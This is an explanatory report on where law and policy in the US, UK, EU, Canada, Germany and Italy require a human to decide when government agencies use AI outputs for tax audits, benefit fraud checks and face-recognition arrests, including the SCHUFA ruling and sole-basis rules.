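# Human decision requirements for government use of AI in enforcement and benefits

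## How AI-assisted government decisions work and where a person decides

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort cases that are too numerous for officials to read one by one. The software helps them choose which tax returns to audit and which benefit claims to check before payment, and find faces in a police database that resemble one in a camera recording. It seldom issues the final decision. It produces an *AI output* (a score, a match, a recommendation, a summary or a draft) that an official then uses. Many laws and policies require a *human decision gate*, or *gate*, which is a point in the process where a named person, the *reviewer*, must decide before the agency acts on an AI output.

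The effect of requiring a human decision depends heavily on where in the process it is required. Two ordinary cases, a US tax return and a British benefit claim, show this. Both pass through roughly the same stages: data, score, threshold, flag, review, decision, notice and appeal.

### One tax return and one benefit claim

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, scores tax returns with a formula called the Discriminant Function (DIF). The IRS says its computer screening compares a return with norms for similar returns, and that it draws these norms from audits of a random sample. A high score therefore marks a return as unusual but does not identify an error.

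The next step is classification, where a person decides whether to audit the return. Under the IRS's *Case Building, Classification, Storage and Delivery* (2026), the part of the staff manual that governs this step, returns reach the classifier in descending order of DIF score. The manual gives no fixed cut-off, so the threshold presumably depends on how many returns the audit plan has room for. The classifier, an experienced examiner, has to consider the whole return, not only the items that raised its score. That includes comparing it with income reports filed by third parties and judging whether a doubtful item is big enough to matter. A questionable expense of $6,000 is significant against total expenses of $30,000, but ordinarily not against $300,000. The classifier then selects the return for audit or accepts it as filed, and records a reason either way. Managers review classifiers'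 choices, and a different employee carries out the audit.

The taxpayer learns of the audit by letter. Selection "doesn't automatically mean something is wrong", according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's guide *What to do if you receive notification*. The audit may end with no change, because the taxpayer documented every item, or with a change the taxpayer accepts. A taxpayer who disagrees can take the matter to an IRS manager, request mediation or appeal. A taxpayer who receives a formal notice of deficiency has 90 days to petition the US Tax Court.

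Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people of working age on low incomes. New claimants can ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for an advance to cover their bills until their first payment arrives. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record, describes the algorithm that screens these requests. The model uses live claim data to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent. Requests rated high risk go to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines each one before DWP pays any money. The employee does not see the risk rating and is not told that the model sent the case. DWP also mixes in a control group of other requests, so employees can infer little from being given a case. A claimant who is refused can ask for another advance, and DWP states that the ordinary appeal route applies.

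DWP withholds most details of how that model works, but a simpler tool in the same department shows how a score turns into a flag. It scans claimants' online messages for signs that someone is at risk of harm. According to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025), the software searches for certain words and phrases, multiplies them by weights to estimate how likely the message is to be urgent, and marks it as urgent if the result passes a chosen threshold. Setting that threshold is also a human decision, made once for all claimants, about how many harmless messages staff should read to avoid missing urgent ones.

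### Six terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | An AI output that singles out a case for attention and is not itself a finding of wrongdoing | The model marks a request for an advance as high risk |
| Adverse decision | A decision that harms the person concerned, such as a refusal, penalty, debt, audit or arrest | An official refuses the advance |
| False positive | A flagged case in which nothing is wrong | The high-risk request came from an honest claimant |
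| Precision | The share of flagged cases in which something is in fact wrong | Staff check 100 flags and find 20 real problems, so precision is 20% |
| Override | A reviewer's decision that departs from the AI output | The official approves the high-risk request |
| Automation bias | The tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it to be wrong | The official holds a payslip that settles the matter and refuses anyway, because the score is high |

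Precision is the term people most often misunderstand. DWP reports that its advances model is about three times as effective at finding fraud as a random control sample. Suppose that two in every hundred requests are fraudulent (an invented figure). Random checks would then find two frauds per hundred cases and the model's flags would find six, so 94 of every 100 people flagged would still not have committed fraud. Most checks that don't use an AI model also find nothing wrong. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, covers DWP's Targeted Case Review, a programme for checking existing claims. It reports that 20% of the claims staff reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, compared with the 24% DWP had expected.

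The harm from a false positive depends on what the flag triggers. Honest claimants flagged by the advances model wait a median of one day longer for their money. An audit is considerably more harmful than that delay, and a wrongful arrest is more harmful still.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the same system, counts a flag as correct when the reviewer refuses payment. A wrongful refusal therefore raises the measured precision, so the figure is no more reliable than the reviewers' decisions.

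### Rules, scores and drafts

The systems behind these outputs fall into roughly three kinds, and each leaves the reviewer a different job.

Some systems apply fixed rules. A programmer writes down the conditions, for example that income above a certain limit ends entitlement, and the computer applies them to every claim. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that such automated decisions need no AI. A reviewer can compare the rule with the statute and check the facts.

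Statistical scoring works from examples. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) explains in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that experts had to supply the knowledge in older rule-based systems, whereas machine learning finds correlations in past data. The DIF formula and the advances model are both forms of statistical scoring. A high score reflects a resemblance to earlier cases rather than a legal condition, so the reviewer has to determine whether there is an actual problem and, if so, what it is. The earlier cases also reflect the judgments people made at the time. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that used its past admission files in the 1980s to build a program for sorting applications. The program reproduced the selectors' bias against women and people with an immigrant background.

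Language models can summarise a claimant's file, draft a letter or propose reasons for a refusal, and the process may involve no score, threshold or flag. The danger is often an omission, such as a summary that leaves out a doctor's letter and so shapes the decision before the reviewer reads anything. Agents are language models that can also carry out steps in other software. They can combine prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, which Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) insist on separating in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. The program that drafts a refusal may also have permission to send it, so an approval step is needed before sending.

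### Where the person stands

A person may approve each case, handle only the exceptions, or watch the totals.

The IRS classifier comes close to approving each case, since he or she decides on every return received, including those that go no further, but the ranking determines which returns he or she sees. At DWP, an employee sees only the requests that the model or another control picks out, plus the control group, and the rest go through. The department writes that a human makes all payment decisions, yet in the same record it mentions requests "that are approved automatically". These statements are consistent only if an automatic approval does not count as a decision. An automatic approval does the claimant no harm, which is a decent reason to treat approvals differently from rejections. In a letter to MPs, covered in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*,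 DWP's top official reported that staff had rejected around 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years. By comparison, the department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone.

A person can supervise an AI system by monitoring its overall results instead of approving individual cases. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists what this involves: recording every override, tracking how often overrides happen, auditing a sample of the decision logs (for example, 10%) that includes favourable and unfavourable outcomes, and having the authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. This supervision is not a gate, because the agency acts on each output without waiting for anyone. But it can reveal patterns that an employee reviewing a single request could not notice. DWP's fairness assessment found that the model flagged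 requests from some age groups more often than those from claimants aged 35 to 44, while reviewers confirmed those flags less often. The department decided to retrain the model.

The point at which a person decides can also move. Under the IRS manual, an automated tool should replace the human classifier "when appropriate". The first person to look closely at a return classified this way may then be the examiner who opens the audit, after the agency has already selected the return. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation advises regulators to involve people above all in consequential decisions, such as licensing and enforcement, and treats triage and flagging inconsistencies as lower-risk uses of AI. That is a sensible starting point, but it understates the effect of triage when a flag is enough to trigger an audit.

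### What a gate is supposed to prevent

Requiring a person to decide is meant to limit three failures: an agency acts on a wrong AI output, the data omit a circumstance that matters, or nobody is accountable for the decision.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the standard example of wrong outputs taking effect unchecked. Between 2016 and 2019, it compared tax office income data with what benefit recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally required to check the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, under targets that favoured volume over accuracy. Even proper review can miss errors, so according to the EDPS checklist, a system that often needs human correction should not go into production.

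Circumstances missing from the data are harder to catch, because a reviewer who looks at the same data as the model will tend to miss them too. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare case that involves undocumented hardship, or income records that conflict with what the claimant declared. The system should alert an official and hand over the case. The official still needs some way to learn the missing fact, and often only the person concerned can supply it. In a tax audit, the taxpayer does this after the notice, by sending in receipts.

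Sometimes nobody is accountable for a decision. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes for fear of scrutiny from above. It would not have been quite true to say that either the adviser or the computer had chosen a job seeker's category. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that officials may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. Automation bias also contributes to this problem, and experiments have measured its effect on officials.

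### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

Lawmakers worried about automated decisions long before the technology was ready. In the 1970s a news report revealed that the French government wanted to link its files on citizens under a single identifier, in a project called SAFARI, and the scandal led to a data protection law. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, traces the modern rule back to that law. The French legislators had heard of "crime coefficients" in the United States. They accepted that human decisions might be fallible, but feared a general "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". Another French Sénat document, from the 1977–78 session, contains a warning that computer data alone could produce a stereotyped image of a person.

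Article 2 of the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), the final text of what became the 1978 law, covered decisions that involve a judgment on human behaviour. Administrations and private bodies could not use an automated profile of someone's personality as the sole ground (*seul fondement*) for such a decision, and courts could not use one as a ground at all. Article 3 added a right to know and contest the information and the reasoning.

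The EU's data protection directive of 1995 extended the idea to every member state. While drafting it, the European Commission objected to decisions that rest only on a person's "data shadow". It also warned that officials may give too much weight to a machine's result because of its "apparently objective and incontrovertible character". Parliament and the Council added exceptions to what had begun as a general ban, so Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, calls the result a "qualified right". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 replaced the directive. Its Article 22 concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Parliament had wanted it to cover decisions based "solely or predominantly" on such processing, but Djeffal shows that the final compromise was narrower.

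The word "solely" can obscure the difference between who makes a decision and what evidence it rests on. If a police officer arrests a man only because a face recognition system picked him out, a person made the decision but the system supplied all the evidence. If a program stops a benefit after checking payslips, bank records and the claimant's own signed statement, the evidence is ample but no person was involved. A rule requiring a person to decide would block the program's decision and allow the arrest, while a rule requiring evidence beyond an AI system's output would do the opposite.

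## Which decisions the law reserves for a person

Rules about who must decide apply only to cases that meet a legal test, and the tests differ between jurisdictions. Some depend on whether a person took part in the decision, others on how much the AI output influenced it or on what the citizen stands to lose. The tests differ most when software scores a case and an official confirms the result, which is a very common arrangement.

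In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency runs its own model, which gives every existing claim a fraud score from 0 to 100. One claim scores 87. An official opens the file, spends four minutes on it and confirms the suspicion of fraud. The agency stops the payments and demands repayment of the last six months' benefits. Only some of the legal tests depend on whether the official did any real thinking in those four minutes, so the example leaves that open for now.

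### "Solely" in the GDPR, and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ..." if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping a benefit clearly has such an effect. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their reliability or economic situation.

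The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats the article as a prohibition in principle, although it reads like a right that people have to claim. An agency can therefore breach it even if nobody complains. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. A benefits agency will usually need the third exception. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as something a law may authorise. The safeguards must include the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and challenge the decision. A parliament can therefore let a program stop benefits, as long as claimants can have a person look at the case afterwards.

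Read literally, Article 22 does not cover the invented case, because an official made the decision. A dispute about a German credit score has made that reading less certain.

SCHUFA is a private company that sells lenders a score for how likely a consumer is to repay. A lender turned down a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse took no action against the company, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

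In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. On the score's effect, the referring court in Wiesbaden had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low.

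The judges also worried that if the score were treated as merely preparatory, companies could avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another sign off on the decision. The applicant would then get no explanation, because the scoring company would not owe her one and the lender would not have the information.

The Court did not examine how carefully bank staff read loan applications. Someone at the bank may well have read OQ's, but on the Court's reasoning the decision that mattered had already been made. The same reasoning makes the agency's own statistics important in the benefit case. If officials stop payments in 97 of every 100 high-scoring cases, a claimant has a good argument that the score is the decision. The figure would not be conclusive, because conscientious officials would also agree with a model that was nearly always right. But an agency relying on that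 explanation should have independent evidence of its model's accuracy, which the same officials' confirmations don't provide.

It is also unclear whether the ruling applies to an agency that both calculates the score and makes the decision. The Court's reasoning was based on a situation with three parties. A single agency holds both the model and the file and can explain both, so that part of the reasoning is much weaker. The circumvention argument still applies, because two offices in the same agency can divide the work as easily as two companies can.

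### The British replacement for Article 22

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) notes that the new articles are not retroactive.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The central issue is now whether the official's four minutes count as meaningful involvement, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, has drafted criteria for judging this.

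The bigger change is to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Under the GDPR, these are unlawful unless an exception applies. In Britain, the agency may make them if it provides the four safeguards in Article 22C: it must inform claimants about the decision, and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, the ICO sees this as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards". The government calls it a "more permissive framework", as quoted in Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*.

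The person's role has in effect moved from before the decision to after it. On automated decision-making (ADM), the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human *involvement*, which happens while the decision is being made, from human *intervention*, which someone can request after the decision is made. A claimant who needs intervention has already lost the money and has to know that they can ask.

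The new arrangement has some merit. Under the old rule, an agency without statutory authority had a strong incentive to put an official in front of the screen and call the process human. It can now admit that the decision is automated, as long as it accepts the safeguards. Agencies may still not admit this, since they can avoid the safeguards by claiming meaningful human involvement.

Two prohibitions on solely automated decisions remain. An agency cannot make such a decision if it relies on "recognised legitimate interest", a set of purposes that the law has approved in advance. The second prohibition matters more for benefits. An agency cannot use "special category" data, such as health, ethnicity or religion, in such a decision unless the person explicitly consents, or there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by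 law. A fraud model for unemployment claims might manage without health data, but a model for disability claims almost certainly couldn't.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft published for consultation, lists refusing a benefit, determining a tax liability and issuing a penalty among decisions with legal effect. It also excludes systems that only apply a rule a person has already set. For example, a shop that programs its till to reject certain payment cards has made that decision itself. By the same logic, an agency could argue that a program that ends every claim above an income limit makes no decision of its own. The draft does not discuss that case, and its benefit example involves profiling.

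The same section of the Act sets two other standards, one for the police and one for the intelligence services. The police standard defines "solely automated" in the same way, but only adverse effects count. A force may also withhold the safeguards, for example to protect an investigation, if it reconsiders the decision as soon as it reasonably can and with meaningful human involvement. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", so the opportunity is enough even if nobody uses it.

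Article 22D also allows ministers to specify by regulation, subject to parliamentary approval, that a certain kind of human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. A future regulation could settle whether a four-minute confirmation counts.

### "Principal basis" in US federal policy

In memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs management policy across the US federal government, defined AI as "high-impact" when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on matters such as civil rights or access to government services. Because the wording is "a principal basis" and not "the principal basis", an output can presumably qualify as one of several main grounds. A use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight".

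The memorandum's definition of AI excludes software that follows only rules written by people. It therefore does not cover a program that ends benefits for everyone above an income limit, even if the results are harsh.

OMB lists purposes for which it presumes AI is high-impact. The benefits entry includes applications, continued eligibility, penalties and "detection of fraudulent use or attempted use of government services". The law enforcement entry includes identifying suspects and matching faces. The IRS (2026) has added AI that influences audit selection to its version of the list.

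The hypothetical fraud score is therefore presumed high-impact, and the official's confirmation doesn't change that. To rebut the presumption, an agency official has to explain in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer why the use does not meet the definition, and the agency has to publish a summary of the determination. The Chief AI Officer can reopen the determination at any time.

High-impact status brings seven minimum practices:

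- testing before deployment
- an impact assessment, including review by someone who did not develop the system
- monitoring after deployment
- training for the people who operate the system
- human oversight, intervention and accountability
- access to human review and appeal
- a way for users and the public to give feedback

None of the required risk management practices requires a person to decide each case. Human oversight must be "suitable for high-impact use cases", and the agency must offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". A footnote gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately, making it impracticable to wait for human approval. The principal basis test triggers a risk management programme in which the agency chooses how much human decision-making to include, so the test is not the American equivalent of Article 22.

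OMB gave agencies a year to document these practices and told them to stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, although agencies should still apply the practices where practicable. The same officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Waivers must be recertified every year, and the officer cannot delegate the power to grant them. The practices don't apply to the intelligence agencies.

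### Canada's impact levels

Canada's rules on automated decision systems apply whether or not a person must make the decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that federal departments use to make "an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client". It defines an automated decision system as technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers".

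The word "assists" gives the directive a very wide scope. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes scores and summaries shown to an officer, even if the officer makes the final decision. One of its examples is estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent. Opening an investigation into someone's conduct counts as an administrative decision, so the rules can apply well before anyone loses a benefit. The directive also covers pilots that affect real clients, which most of the American requirements do not.

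The guide excludes spam filters and software that checks for an empty field or applies a clear statutory age limit. A larger gap is that the Canada Revenue Agency, the tax authority, is exempt because of its founding legislation. It therefore does not have to comply when it scores tax returns, although a department that scores benefit claims does.

Before launching a system, the department fills in a questionnaire. The percentage score places the project at one of four levels, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. A Level I decision usually has brief, reversible effects. The effects are likely to be reversible and short-term at Level II, ongoing and difficult to reverse at Level III, and irreversible at Level IV.

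The 2023 text of the Directive allows decisions "without direct human involvement" at the two lower levels. At Levels III and IV, the process must include specific points where a person can intervene, and "the final decision must be made by a human". A Level III system also needs approval from a deputy head, the most senior civil servant in a department, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The government amended the Directive in June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the changes as improving transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring, and doesn't mention a change to the human decision rule.

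The Directive covers the hypothetical fraud score, but the score's level is debatable. Level II seems to fit if the harm is only wrongly withheld money, since the department can repay it. An eviction after three months of missed rent is harder to undo and suggests Level III. The department has some influence over the result because it answers the questionnaire about its own system. At Level III, the official's confirmation would satisfy the requirement for a human final decision, and the 2023 wording sets no minimum standard for how closely the official must review the case.

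### Discretion in Germany and Italy

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*), an authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of judgment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). An authority has discretion when, for example, a statute says that it "may" do something. A margin of judgment is leeway in applying a vague term such as "suitable".

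The amount at stake does not affect this test. A computer can send the bill for a large fee if a fixed formula sets the amount, but an official must decide on a small discretionary grant. The reasoning is that when a decision depends on circumstances the legislature did not spell out, someone who can notice those circumstances should weigh them.

Section 35a does not, however, govern most benefits and taxes, which have their own procedural codes. For social benefits, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code allows full automation if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also consider relevant facts the claimant supplies that the automatic process would miss. This condition is looser than the one in section 35a, and it applies to one of the areas where agencies make the most decisions. Neither section applies in the invented case, because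 an official's confirmation means the act was not entirely automated.

Italy's rule comes from its highest administrative court, the Council of State. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts, and some were sent far from home for no intelligible reason. In judgment 8472 of December 2019, the court ruled that the people affected must be able to understand how an algorithm works, that it must not discriminate, and that it must not be the only basis for a decision. To meet the last requirement, the decision must involve a person who can check, validate or refute (*controllare, validare ovvero smentire*) the automatic result.

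The same Italian judgment rejected the idea that public bodies may use algorithms only for decisions without discretion, but it requires someone who can contradict the algorithm. Germany's section 35a, by contrast, bars full automation of discretionary decisions. The Italian test is more demanding for the benefit agency. It is met if an official could have refuted the score, but an official who saw only the number 87 and a button did not have the information to do so.

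### The high-risk list in the EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 resembles product safety law. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, and Annex III lists the high-risk purposes. One entry covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. The fraud score fits that description if the agency uses it to decide whose payments to stop.

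Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a preparatory task, but the exemption does not cover systems that profile people. A model that predicts fraud by individual claimants does profile them, so it is not exempt even if it only detects suspicious claims and an official confirms each revocation in a separate step.

Under the Act's preamble, systems that tax and customs authorities use for administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. An audit selection model that the IRS presumes to be high-impact could therefore fall outside the high-risk list if a European tax authority used it.

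High-risk status requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it, and the agency to assign people to do so, but it does not by itself reserve each decision for a person. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the purposes listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until these duties apply, a European claimant who wants a human decision has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

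### One fraud score under every test

| Test | What switches it on | Does the official's confirmation avoid it? | Result for the fraud score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A serious decision based solely on automated processing | Usually, but perhaps not if officials nearly always follow the score | If caught, unlawful unless an exception applies, in practice a law with safeguards |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | No meaningful human involvement in a significant decision | Only if the four minutes were meaningful | If caught, allowed with four safeguards, and restricted if the model uses health data |
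| US M-25-21 | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | No | Presumed high-impact, so seven practices apply unless the agency rebuts the presumption or obtains a waiver |
| Canada's Directive | A system assists or replaces judgment in an administrative decision | No | Covered, with a human final decision required at Levels III and IV |
| German procedural codes | An authority issues an act entirely by automatic means | Yes | No restriction from these sections |
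| Italian Council of State | An algorithm is the exclusive basis of a decision | Only if the official could check and refute the score | Unlawful if he or she could not |
| EU AI Act | The system's purpose is on the high-risk list | No | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |

### Calling the output support

If a test depends on how much an output influenced a decision, an agency can avoid the test by describing the output as support. SCHUFA tried this when it said that its customers made the decisions. An agency could do the same under OMB's memorandum, where a footnote says that AI can be part of a process in a high-impact category without being high-impact itself, if its output isn't actually a principal basis for the decision.

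The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used this reasoning for summaries of public comments. A US agency that proposes a rule generally has to invite comments and respond to the significant ones. The National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) reports that an EPA regional office is piloting generative AI to summarise comments and draft the replies. The EPA says this use is not high-impact because the AI's output is not the "principal basis" for decisions.

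The EPA's description is accurate if staff read the original comments and use the summaries as an index. If they read only the summaries, an objection that a summary omits cannot affect the rule, and the draft reply will not mention it either. The official who signs the rule still makes the decision, but without information that the law intended him or her to have. An outsider can't tell from a label in an inventory of AI uses which of these is happening.

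The EPA does not apply this argument to a model that ranks large producers of hazardous waste for inspection and enforcement. It classifies the model as high-impact even though people still decide what to do about any violation. The agency evidently accepts that choosing whom to inspect can be consequential in itself. Benefit agencies that describe their fraud scores as mere triage could usefully acknowledge this too.

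Evidence from private employers suggests that the label "decision support" is often wrong. The ICO engaged with more than 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Inside Privacy reports that many called their tools decision support, but the ICO found that the tools were often making the decisions in practice, without meaningful human involvement. These employers took part voluntarily, so they were probably not the worst offenders.

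Canada's Directive already covers systems that support a decision, so agencies mostly can't avoid its requirements by arguing that an official makes the final decision. The AI Act's profiling rule rules out the same argument for systems that evaluate individuals. Agencies can still dispute a system's impact level or purpose.

### Why agencies want narrow triggers

Agencies have a reasonable case for keeping the trigger narrow. When the White House (2025) announced the OMB memorandum, the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, said that agencies were falling behind in adopting AI, "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". An official announcing a new policy can be expected to criticise the previous one. Still, an office that has to complete an impact assessment before it can use AI to summarise a long file may well go without the summary, and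 people may then wait longer for decisions.

If every AI output needs human approval, officials will spend most of their day approving things that were never in doubt, and they are likely to give the cases that need thought just as little attention. The case against requiring approval is clearest for favourable decisions. If an official had to approve every Universal Credit advance, people who urgently need the money would wait longer for it. Article 22 of the GDPR does not explicitly distinguish between good and bad outcomes, but the British rules for the police count only adverse effects, which seems a sensible way to limit when a person must decide.

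A trigger that depends on the agency's own opinion of its software's influence is harder to defend. The agency wants to use the system and holds nearly all the evidence about whether officials ever disagree with its outputs. OMB's requirement to publish a summary of each determination helps somewhat, but a statement that an output is not a principal basis for a decision gives a claimant little to contest. A figure would be more useful, such as the share of high-scoring claims in which the official decided against the score. The Wiesbaden court relied on a similar fact when it found that banks almost always followed SCHUFA.

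## Rules that an AI output cannot be the only ground for enforcement

Under a *sole-basis rule*, an AI output cannot by itself justify an enforcement action or other adverse decision. The rule concerns the evidence for a decision, so an official who thinks hard about a case and has full authority to decide it either way still breaks the rule if the AI output is the only evidence for the action.

ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a detective in Florence, Kentucky, allegedly relied only on a face recognition match to identify Alain Vizcay Osorio as the man who had presented a fraudulent cheque at a bank. The detective obtained a warrant, and Osorio went to jail in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank. The arrest would have complied with a rule that required only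 human decisions, because at least two officials, the detective and whoever issued the warrant, had made a decision before it.

### The main texts

In September 2023, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose agencies enforce immigration law, adopted Directive 026-11. The directive barred those agencies from using a face recognition match as the sole basis for law enforcement or civil enforcement, and separately required human examiners to review possible matches before any such action. An examiner's agreement with a match therefore did not count as the additional evidence needed to act. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website* highlights the rule's coverage of civil enforcement. This coverage matters because most immigration arrests are civil, and the people arrested have fewer procedural protections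 than criminal suspects.

The EU's AI Act contains several such rules. Article 26(10) covers police who search recorded footage for a face, which the Act calls "post-remote" identification. They may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output. They also need authorisation from a court or a comparable authority, within 48 hours at the latest. No authorisation is needed for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. Osorio's case went wrong at that step, so in a similar European case the main safeguard would be the rule against relying solely on the output.

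Article 14(5) adds that nobody may act on a biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, the fields where a wrong match does the most damage, if they consider two checks disproportionate. Both articles belong to the high-risk duties that the Digital Omnibus postponed to December 2027. Two related provisions already apply because they are on the Act's list of prohibited practices. Police may not base an adverse decision solely on live face recognition, and nobody may use AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. The second prohibition does not cover a system that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime, which describes fairly well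 what the additional evidence should be.

Under the EU's 2016 passenger-data directive, airlines hand over booking records, and a police unit in each country automatically compares them with databases and risk criteria. Article 6 requires an official to review each match individually. Article 7 also bars the authorities from basing a decision that significantly affects someone only on the automated processing.

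The CJEU upheld the directive in June 2022, in case C-817/19, *Ligue des droits humains*, but interpreted it strictly. It noted that in 2018 and 2019, human review had found the automated match to be wrong for at least five of every six people identified. If the reviewers were right, the matching had a precision of at most about 17%. The Court held that the unit must not pass a match to the authorities if the review produces no reasonable suspicion, and that the authorities should give preference to the human review over the automated result. It also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their assessment criteria without human intervention. One reason was that it might be impossible to find out why such a program had picked a passenger, and without that information a reviewer has little to check.

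The same figure suggests that the human check was working, at least in the sense that officials were willing to reject the computer's output. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, bank staff almost always went along with a low score.

Several US states have laws against relying solely on a face recognition match. Most of these laws concern *probable cause*, the standard of suspicion that police need for an arrest or a warrant. Washington (2020) and Colorado (2022) do not allow a match to be the sole basis for probable cause, but police may combine it with other lawfully obtained evidence. Alabama (2022) has a similar rule. Maryland (2024) requires the additional evidence to be independently obtained. Virginia (2022) went further and barred matches from affidavits used to establish probable cause, while allowing them as evidence of innocence. ID Tech reports that a New Jersey legislative committee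 has advanced a bill limiting the use of matches in arrest warrants.

Read literally, Washington's statute is satisfied by a match plus almost any other fact, such as the suspect living in the same city. Virginia's version avoids this by requiring the other evidence to be sufficient on its own. But a judge who never hears about the match can't tell which of the other evidence resulted from it.

Far fewer such rules cover audits, inspections and other regulatory enforcement. *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), a recommendation by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, does not contain one. Under the recommendation, agencies should consider whether a tool will "devolve decisional authority to automated systems", and should train staff to assess its outputs before relying on them. When an agency notifies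 a company or person of an action taken during an investigation, inspection, audit or prosecution, it should specify whether an algorithmic tool provided a "meaningful basis" for the action. The recommendation is not binding, and it would allow an inspection based on a score alone if the agency disclosed this. Relying on a score alone may be reasonable for an inspection, which is a way of gathering evidence, but it would not be reasonable for a fine.

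### A match and nothing else

Osorio sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. On 6 November 2026, US District Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", ID Tech reports. The judge also saw "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had fully explained how he arrived at Osorio's name.

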